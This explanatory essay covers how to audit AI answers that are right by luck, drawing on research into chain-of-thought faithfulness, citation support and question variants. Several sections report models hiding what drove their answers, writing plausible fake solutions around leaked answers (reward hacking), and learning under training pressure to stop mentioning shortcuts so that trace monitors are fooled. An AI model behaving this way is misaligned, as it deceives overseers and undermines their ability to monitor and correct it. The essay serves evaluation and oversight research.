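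2. Show the search results and the pages the model opened, with the years masked. The grader records which pages meet the criteria and which year they support.
3. Show the reasoning trace without its final answer. The grader checks each factual claim against the pages and each step against the ones before it.
4. Show the final answer, still masked. The grader decides whether the reasoning supports it, then submits a score that nobody can change.
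5. Reveal the years and the reference answer. The grader may add a second score, but only by naming a specific flaw or a specific mistake in the first assessment.

The grader has to see the final answer before giving the first score, just as a judge applying *Joiner* has to look at the expert's conclusion. The grader doesn't need to know which model wrote the response, how well that model usually does, or what other graders thought. A second grader should follow the same steps without seeing the first grader's scores.

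In the last step, the grader learns whether the answer was right and checks the reasoning again for anything they missed. If the model answered 1954 and the grader had missed that the page described a third bridge, learning that the answer was wrong could prompt them to find the mistake. If the model answered 1930 because of the newspaper, the grader would find no flaw in the reasoning and leave the score unchanged. Graders should recheck right answers too. Even then, they will probably search harder when they know an answer is wrong, so any comparison between right and wrong answers should use the first scores.

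## Does an AI's written reasoning show how it reached the answer?

A grader who follows this order can tell whether a trace supports the answer, but not whether the trace produced it. The model may have settled on 1931 before writing the trace, then written the steps a reader would expect. If 1931 was a guess, the model was right by luck, even though the trace contains no errors.

Although a model writes one word at a time and gives its answer last, it does a great deal of calculation before each word, and that calculation can favour one answer as soon as the model has read the question. The written reasoning then only has to lead plausibly to that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that predicted models' answers from their internal activity before they had written any explanation. Researchers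 could also push the models into a different answer, and the models then made up facts to support it. In a study by Savage and colleagues, GPT-4 explained its diagnoses in several styles with almost the same accuracy in each, so it may also have favoured a diagnosis before writing the explanation.

A reasoning trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Nobody can yet determine this by inspecting the model directly, so researchers change something and see what happens to the answer and the trace.

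### Planting a hint

The most common test gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers know about.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert chose B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Check whether the model mentions the hint.

If the model switched its answer and never mentioned the hint, it probably left out what decided the answer. Anthropic used this kind of test in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite the study as evidence that reasoning traces often don't reveal the cues behind a model's behaviour.

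*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A misleading hint influenced the answer in 10,506 cases.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the final response | 32.3% |
| Only in the final response | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Reading the traces would have revealed the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for reading only the final responses. But outside auditors often can't read the traces. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine, and a summary could easily omit a hint.

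The test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this criticism and looks for unfaithful traces in less artificial settings. It found some that gave a false reason and others that omitted an important part of the decision. Misleading hints also mostly produce wrong answers, so testing for lucky successes requires hints that happen to be right.

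### Asking the question in reverse

Arcuschin and colleagues ask an AI a yes-or-no question comparing two things, then swap the two things and ask again, so exactly one answer should be "yes". They plant nothing in the prompt to sway the answer.

In one pair of questions, researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. Its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, which is correct and also implies that the salt flat is south of the river. But when the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. Its stated reason was now that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

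A grader who saw only the first trace would give it full marks, because its facts are accurate and prove the answer. But if the model had based its answer on the hemispheres, it should have answered "yes" to the reversed question. Many of the answers probably came from a bias towards "no" on questions of this form.

The two counts also show that this model's "no" is weak evidence. The model answered "no" 99% of the time when that was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If all its other answers were "yes", the likelihood ratio for a "yes" was 37.

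The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, asking each question ten times. They flagged a pair if a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" could explain which version it did worse on. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
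| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The models that reason at length before answering did much better. Their few failures may not be real, since Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, and the last three rows represent only 18, 7 and 2 pairs. The test can also miss a great deal, because a model that answers both versions correctly passes even if it wrote both traces to fit answers it had already chosen.

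Another possible explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. In about half of the flagged pairs, the model changed only its facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. But in 18% of them it kept the facts and changed the argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. (Both shares are medians across the eight models with the most flagged pairs.)

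The same paper describes traces in which a model presents a guess as a proof. One competition problem is to find every positive whole number *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* above 1. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but the same model classified the step as invalid when the researchers showed it the step in a separate conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one.

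### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Researchers can also alter the trace to test whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the model gives the same answer with half of the trace missing, it didn't need that half. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

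A written step can accurately reflect a model's reasoning even if the model didn't need that step to reach its answer. For example, if a model checks its result three times, deleting two of the checks doesn't change the answer.

Tests that insert mistakes into the written reasoning are harder to interpret. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models carried the error forward in 28% of cases, bypassed it in 45% and corrected it in 27%. The models that corrected the error must have used the written reasoning, because a model can't correct an error without using the text that contains it. A researcher who looked only at whether the answer survived would probably miss this and conclude that the reasoning was irrelevant in 72% of cases, which is the bypassed and corrected cases combined.

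In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the model answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. Their method, MATCHA, adds stray fragments of text to the question, chosen to disrupt the explanation but not the answer. In one example, three children hold 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the model has to give the total. DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 16, but its explanation counted one of the fragments as a fourth child with 2 balloons, reached 18, and included a comment that this didn't match.

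The researchers tested five small open models on questions the models had originally answered correctly. Their averages imply that 6% to 23% of the answers that stayed correct now came with wrong reasoning, depending on the model. Much of this effect didn't require carefully chosen fragments. In one comparison, the method produced a right answer with wrong reasoning for 14.7% of the questions, and random fragments did so for 10.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, graded the explanations and may have misjudged some.

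These results show that a model can keep giving the right answer while its explanation gets much worse. They don't show how often this happens when the model reasons before answering, as most models now do. Jiang and colleagues had the model answer before explaining because, when the reasoning comes first, damaging it often changes the answer too.

A model's answer can also contradict a good trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined models under social pressure to change their answers to multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the trace supported the right option and the model still gave a wrong one. In 84% of these cases, the right option was still the model's most probable choice immediately after the trace. Forcing the final answer to agree with the trace did more harm than good.

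### Measuring how early the model can answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, adapted the cutting test to detect hidden shortcuts. They trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it while writing what looked like ordinary solutions.

One problem asked how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain conditions. The model's trace ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The right answer is 48, but that product is 96. The model had written a plausible formula and given the leaked answer as its result.

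The detector, called TRACE, relies on the shortcut being easier than solving the problem. It cuts the trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. The score is the area under the curve of these success rates, which is roughly their average. The following figures are invented.

| Share of the trace kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
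|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when the model works the answer out | 10% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 45% |
| Success when the model copies the leaked answer | 80% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score is higher than the model's average before training. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. In one experiment with mathematics problems, TRACE came close to 1, while a judge model that read the traces levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the judge less than 0.1. The judge did badly because the traces contained reasonable justifications for code that the model had copied.

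These were small models trained to exploit loopholes that the researchers had planted, so the method may work less well on shortcuts that arise naturally. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from an easy question. A model that learned the Aldermoor date in training can give it without a reasoning trace, and recall is a legitimate way to answer a factual question. But if the trace attributes the date to the council's page, an early answer suggests that the model, like Miss Not with the trial evidence, had a good reason available but may not have used it.

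### When the model needs the written steps

Despite this evidence, the trace must contribute to the answer when a problem is hard enough. A typical model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to store intermediate results, mainly in the text it has written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also concludes that how much the trace contributes depends on the difficulty of the task.

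Jiang and colleagues' figures fit this view. When the five models had to answer before reasoning, they got 71% to 85% of one-step arithmetic problems right, but only 10% to 25% of problems with several steps. Some of that gap would remain if the models could reason first, because the problems with several steps are harder.

Even when a reasoning trace helps a model reach its answer, the text may not describe how the model got there. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares traces to words people mumble to jog their memory, which help but don't explain the reasoning. These findings come mostly from small or open models, and researchers on both sides accept that they may not apply to the newest ones.

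The argument from difficulty is also weakest for simple factual questions. Finding out when a bridge opened may take one page or one remembered fact, so the model rarely needs a long trace and can easily write one for show. It can also add citations for show, as the next section discusses.

Newer designs may weaken the argument further. OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The term generally means that a model repeats part of its internal calculation before producing the next word, so it can take more steps without writing them down. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI's chief scientist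 co-authored, warned that the opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Some current models can also control what they write in their reasoning traces. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any newer model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring this ability didn't exist yet.

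### Rewarding the steps

If answer-only rewards reinforce lucky successes, developers could reward good steps instead. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems. Rewarding answers alone gave similar answer accuracy, but getting the steps right required feedback on them or a model that imitated such feedback. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label individual steps and trained a model to score them. According to Ye and colleagues, this kind of model was much better at picking the best of many solutions than one trained only on whether final answers were right.

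Ye and colleagues use a short formula to show what goes wrong with answer-only rewards. Let α be the share of solutions with sound reasoning and ε the chance that an unsound solution reaches the right answer. If sound solutions are always right and each right answer earns 1 point, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

The second term is the reward for lucky successes. Ye and colleagues assume that ε is small, but it appears to be larger in their own data. They took 2,000 samples from a small mathematics model, and Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of those with correct answers. If half of all the solutions were sound, ε would be about 36%.

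Adding step scores to the reward creates a different problem. The scoring model was trained on a fixed set of solutions, and as the main model changes during training, its solutions become unlike any in that set. The scoring model misjudges some of these new solutions, and training then reinforces those it rates too highly.

Ye and colleagues use step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. Their method, PROF, generates extra solutions to each problem and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It keeps the right answers with the best step scores. In one version, it also drops wrong answers with good step scores, so that training doesn't penalise good reasoning that happened to end in a wrong answer. The reward for the remaining solutions depends only on the answer. They report that PROF improves both accuracy and the quality of the reasoning.

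The filter is fairly weak. When it discarded half of the solutions with correct answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while random deletion would remove 50%. The share of flawed solutions among those kept would therefore fall from 26% to about 18%, and the filter would also discard 44% of the sound ones. Filtering also preserves the incentive to write for a high score, because a solution still has to score well to be kept. The score is based only on the text, so it can't show whether the written steps produced the answer.

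### What happened when training put pressure on the trace

Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

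If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would correspond to the following numbers at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. The number mentioned fell by only about 10%, while use of the vocabulary fell by 61%, so the model probably described many of the shortcuts it still mentioned in fewer or milder words. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for that vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

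This was one small run that was not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the traces were no longer visible, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the pressure on the traces caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

If developers trained models to raise an audit score, that would put similar pressure on traces. A model could raise its score by checking which town a page describes, or by learning to write "I have confirmed that this page is about Aldermoor" without checking, which is usually easier.

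Developers should therefore keep the score out of the reward. They should also avoid using it to filter training data or to choose repeatedly among versions of a model, because both favour traces that score well, whether or not the reasoning is sound. They can still act on what an audit finds. If it shows that a model often confuses places with similar names, they could make the search tool show the town beside each result, then repeat the audit with new questions.

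A complete ban on training for honest traces would go too far, however. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6% by training models to disclose what influenced them. In another study they cite, training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. Developers who train models this way need to audit them with different tests from those used in training, since a model may learn to disclose only the kinds of hint it was trained on.

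## What counts as a sound reason for a factual answer?

A model can reach a factual answer by recalling it from training, looking it up in a source, or inferring it from other facts. Many answers combine these methods, and each method can produce a true answer by luck.

| Route | What makes the reasoning sound | Example of a lucky success |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model's memory is reliable for questions of this kind, and the answer came from that memory. | The model has learned only that many bridges opened around 1931, and guesses that year. |
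| Lookup | A trustworthy source supports the claim about the right thing at the right time, and the model used it. | The model reads the Penholt page. |
| Inference | Every fact is accurate, the facts together support the answer, and the model drew the answer from them. | Asked who was mayor when the bridge opened, the model gets the year wrong but names the right person, who was in office in both years. |

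### Is a reliable memory enough?

Recalled answers are the hardest to grade. If a model answers "1931" without searching or writing a trace, the grader has no reasoning to check. But people also know many things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, without remembering how they learned them.

On one view, a reliable memory is reason enough. If a model is nearly always right about a certain kind of question because it learned the facts in training, its next answer of that kind isn't lucky, even if the model can't defend it. On the other view, the model must be able to give grounds, such as a source or an argument, because otherwise a user can't tell knowledge from a confident guess.

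In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 people how much they agreed with each definition. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| a true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
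| a true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that nothing simpler can define | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| a true belief reached through intellectual virtue, by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| a belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

11% of the philosophers thought that language models have knowledge now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and only about 38 were computer scientists, so small differences mean little.

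Justification and intellectual virtue had the most support across the two groups, but this doesn't settle the dispute about memory. Fierro and colleagues quote the philosopher Ernest Sosa's description of an intellectual virtue as a quality that helps someone gain more truth than error. By that description, a reliable memory could count as a virtue without any grounds. Their own, stricter test for models traces an answer to training text that states it, then checks whether the model can distinguish reliable training text from unreliable text. Outside auditors can seldom run this test because developers rarely publish their training data.

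Asking the model for its grounds is much easier. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It correctly listed their fur, milk and warm blood, so it passed the test for justified belief. But in separate conversations it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it failed the stricter version of true belief, which allows no contradictions. This seems harsh, since plenty of zoologists would say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean that nearly all don't.

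A more serious weakness of the test of grounds is that a model can guess an answer and still give good grounds for it when asked, like the student who justifies a diagnosis made at a glance.

Auditors can measure reliability directly, but they have to decide which questions count as similar. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 ways. GPT-4, the best of them, was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 wordings produced the same date. The models were also more consistent about people whose Wikipedia pages had more readers, so a good record on famous people is weak evidence that a model is reliable about an obscure bridge. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. The small model Falcon-7B gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about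 one. These are 2023 models, and newer ones probably remember more.

Reliable memory is the more workable standard for an audit, as long as the auditor has measured its reliability on equally obscure questions of the same kind. The response also shouldn't say an answer came from a page when the model remembered it. Users still need a source to check the answer, which is a good reason to ask models for one.

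### Checking whether a page supports a claim

When a model cites a page, the grader can read the page and check whether it supports the answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for this, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the source.

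The grader first rewrites the statement to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" might become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". A page that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the rewritten statement, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The standard also fixes the time of the statement, because "he died over 15 years ago" can be false one year and true the next.

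This rewriting exposes the Penholt mix-up. "According to this page, Kestrel Bridge opened in 1931" is correct, but adding "in Aldermoor" after "Kestrel Bridge" makes it incorrect. A grader who skips the rewriting may pass the answer.

For longer responses, the grader splits the response into claims, matches each claim to the passages cited for it, and decides whether those passages entail the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passages are. Researchers usually use a language model trained to recognise entailment for the last step.

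The result depends on how finely the grader splits the response. If one sentence gives the bridge's opening year and its architect, and the page supports only the year, a grader that checks whole sentences will fail it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that every claim in a long medical answer needs to be checked individually.

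Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, treat each sentence as one statement and calculate two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and that their cited passages, taken together, entail. (It has nothing to do with recall from memory.)
- Citation precision is the share of citations that help. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages still support the statement without it. If the passages fail to support a statement even together, all of its citations score zero.

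Suppose a model writes three sentences about the Aldermoor bridge.

| Statement | Cited pages | Do they support it together? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | The council's page and the Penholt page | Yes, because the council's page is enough | 1 of 2 |
| It is 80 metres long and cost £40,000. | A survey that gives the length and a newspaper that gives the cost | Yes | 2 of 2 |
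| Its architect was Ada Finch. | A tourist guide that doesn't name the architect | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the three statements have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Three of the five citations help, so citation precision is 60%.

Researchers still use these definitions. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends them to sources that contain more than text. But *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that some sentences need no citation and that the precision score may penalize extra citations too heavily. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it.

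Averages can also hide whether the answer itself is cited. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The response attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to the answer, "three months". An auditor should therefore score the claim that answers the question separately from the rest.

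### How often do citations fall short?

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of producing citations. In one, ChatGPT read five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Correctness was almost the same, at 40.4% and 38.3%, but citation recall was 73.6% for the first and 26.7% for the second.

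A similar gap appears in a widely used product, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Oumi, a company that makes tools for building and checking AI models, tested them on the questions from SimpleQA, using one model to judge the answers and another to judge the citations. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives results for October 2025 and February 2026. The last row below is the product of the first two.

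| | October, Gemini 2 | February, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers whose citations fully supported the overview | 63% | 44% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Accuracy rose while support fell. An overview counted as unsupported if any of its claims lacked support, even if the cited page supported the answer itself, so the figures don't mean that more than half of the correct answers were lucky. In February, the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. If claims were independent, 45% of overviews with two claims would have full support, but only 20% of those with four. Longer overviews would therefore do worse even if each claim were just as well supported, and a change in length could explain some of the decline.

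Oumi also checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on those pages. It reports hand-checking the citation judge on only 25 accurate overviews. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The objection about errors applies mainly to the accuracy figures, because a grader can check whether a page supports a claim without knowing the true answer.

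Medical answers have the same problem. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision at hand. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* provides evidence on the first question. In one of the study's test conditions, about 62% of GPT-5's journal article citations and 36% of its book citations were fully verified.

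SourceCheckup, a system developed at Stanford, tests whether medical sources support the statements that cite them. Stanford HAI's early account of the work covers five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for a version of GPT-4 that searched the web, up to 30% of statements were not supported by any source it gave, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. According to Peng and Feng, the later published study also found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported. The models in the early account are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones, judging by the figures for AI Overviews.

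### Citing a page without using it

A citation can pass all of these checks even if the page had no influence on the answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish a correct citation, whose page supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose page also helped produce it. They use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then finds a page that supports the answer. In their view, a faithful model that answers from memory should either cite itself or omit the citation.

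They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents.

1. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages, and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

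The added phrase states no fact, so it gives the model no reason to cite the passage. When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage and it appeared in the new answer, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The figure was 57% for passages the model had rated relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited the decoy passage, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then placed its citations by matching words. This is quite likely, because Cohere's instructions have the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them.

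Still, the result shows that this model's citations did not reliably show where its answers came from. The result covers one model from 2024, and systems that add citations in other ways could do better or worse.

### Right answers from wrong chains of facts

Some questions, which researchers call multi-hop questions, require a chain of facts. To identify Justin Bieber's brother, a model might use the facts that Justin's father is Jeremy Bieber and that Jeremy is also the father of Jaxon. In a sound chain, every fact is true, each step starts where the previous one ended, and the last step reaches the answer.

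Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) checked chains of reasoning automatically in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Justin Bieber, child of, Jeremy Bieber". The researchers matched every step a model wrote to the closest fact in Freebase, a large knowledge graph, and tested whether the facts formed a path from the question to the right answer.

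Six models answered two sets of questions. On both sets, the score for right answers was on average about 16 points higher than the score for valid chains of reasoning. False facts were the most common fault.

| Question set | Score for answers | Score for chains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex WebQuestions | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 |
| GrailQA | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 |

If we read these scores as rough percentages, about a quarter of ChatGPT's right answers on the first set lacked a valid chain, as did more than four-fifths on the second.

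The true share of right answers without a valid chain is probably lower. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses to the first set. By their judgment, the automatic check had missed 16% of the valid chains, and about 5% of the chains it accepted were invalid. Correcting for both errors raises the chain score from 37.1 to about 42, which cuts the share from a quarter to about 15%. Nguyen and colleagues report no such review for GrailQA, where the chain scores may be very low partly because the models' wording was hard to match to the graph. The method also assumes the graph is complete, so it can count a true fact as an error if Freebase lacks it.

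A chain of facts often leads to the right answer despite a mistake, because the last step can give the same result whether or not an earlier fact is correct. For example, if a question asks who was mayor when a bridge opened, a model that wrongly dates the opening to 1930 will usually still name the right mayor, since mayors tend to serve for several years. A model can also make a mistake and still answer correctly when a question has only a few plausible answers.

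Nguyen and colleagues suspect another explanation, that larger models often know the answer without needing the chain. On GrailQA, the gap between how often answers were correct and how often chains were correct tended to grow with model size. If the model already knew the answer, the answer could be sound as recall even though the written inference is wrong. A grader who finds a false step in the chain for a right answer should therefore fail the explanation, but needs further evidence before calling the answer lucky. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

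### Pages that pass the check for the wrong reasons

Three kinds of page can lead a model to a right answer by luck and also get past an ordinary check of support.

The first is a reliable page about the wrong thing. Rewriting the claim to name Aldermoor reveals the mismatch with the Penholt page only if the cited passage shows which town it describes. Gao and colleagues divide their sources into 100-word passages, and one from the middle of the Penholt page might mention "the bridge" and "1931" without naming the town. An entailment checker might then accept that passage as support for the claim. Graders should see the page's title and opening lines along with the cited passage.

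An outdated page may also still be right. Suppose someone asks who the mayor of Aldermoor is, and the model relies on a page from 12 years ago. If the same person is still in office, the page gives the correct answer, but it isn't a sound reason for it because most towns would have changed mayors by then. The same page would be good evidence of when the bridge opened, since that year can't change. Whether a page is a sound reason depends on its age compared with how often the fact changes. A page from last month is a sound reason to name the mayor, even though the mayor could have resigned yesterday. The grader therefore needs the page's date as well as its text.

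The hardest case is a false or worthless source that gives the right answer. Someone could invent a history of Aldermoor and happen to give the correct year for the bridge's opening, 1931. If an AI took its answer from that page, the answer would match the reference, and the page would name the right bridge and entail the answer. The answer would also meet the standard set by Rashkin and colleagues, which deliberately leaves out the quality of sources.

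AI systems rely on baseless web pages. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google's search listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his win. That answer was false, but a model that relies on this page would also rely on an equally baseless page that happened to be right.

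A page can also contradict itself. Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the overview's three sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, and the other two gave no exact date. If the overview had answered 1986, a checker that stopped at the first matching sentence would have passed it, although the page gave no reason to prefer that year.

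A website's type is only a rough guide to its quality. AI Overviews cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones, so a Facebook citation is only slight evidence of a wrong answer. The grader has to ask how the page's writer could have known the fact. The Aldermoor council has records of its own bridge, and a newspaper of the time could have sent a reporter to the opening. An unsigned page with no sources gives no such reason for trust, even if another page agrees, because that page may have copied it.

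## Can changing the question or the evidence expose luck?

A grader can also test whether an answer is safe (not easily wrong) and sensitive (dependent on the fact) without trusting the model's explanation. The grader can ask the model nearby questions or give it different pages and see what it answers, even though no one can change the year the Aldermoor bridge opened.

Suppose the auditor gives a model three pages and tells it to answer only from them. The Penholt page comes first, then the Aldermoor council's page, then a page about a third Kestrel Bridge, which opened in Eastrick in 1954. The model ignores the name of the town and uses the first page for any question about a Kestrel Bridge. It answers the original question correctly, with 1931. The auditor then tries eight variants.

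| Variant | Right response | Model's response | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | 1931 | 1931 | Yes |
| Reword the question | 1931 | 1931 | Yes |
| Ask when the Penholt bridge opened | 1931 | 1931 | Yes |
| Ask when the Eastrick bridge opened | 1954 | 1931 | No |
| Ask how long the Aldermoor bridge is | 80 metres | 120 metres (Penholt's length) | No |
| Change the year on the council's page to 1934 | 1934 | 1931 | No |
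| Change the year on the Penholt page to 1947 | 1931 | 1947 | No |
| Remove the council's page | "I don't know" | 1931 | No |

The variant score is the share of close variants that the model answers correctly. Here it is 3 out of 8, or 38%. A model that checks the town would score 100%.

The Penholt bridge also opened in 1931, so that question doesn't expose the mistake, but the Eastrick question does because the years differ. A variant can reveal a faulty method only if that method and a sound one would give different answers.

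The score therefore depends heavily on which variants the auditor picks. This model would score 100% on the top three rows, 0% on the other five, and 91% on ten rewordings plus the Eastrick question. A model that replied "1931" to everything would score 50%, so the auditor should report the variants that change the right answer separately from those that don't. Eight variants is also a small sample, since a method that is wrong one time in five could still pass them all by chance.

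### Asking again and rewording

Asking a model the same question again can expose random guessing, but not a mistake the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 15 more responses to each trivia or science question that a model had answered wrong. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as models grew larger, but errors repeated in every attempt did not. A detector that relied on variation between attempts performed at or barely above chance in telling the repeated errors from right answers.

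Asking a different model can help. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But these models answered from memory, and two models that read the Penholt page could easily make the same mistake.

Rewording the question is a somewhat harder test. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some wrong answers also became right, so the net fall understates how many answers changed.

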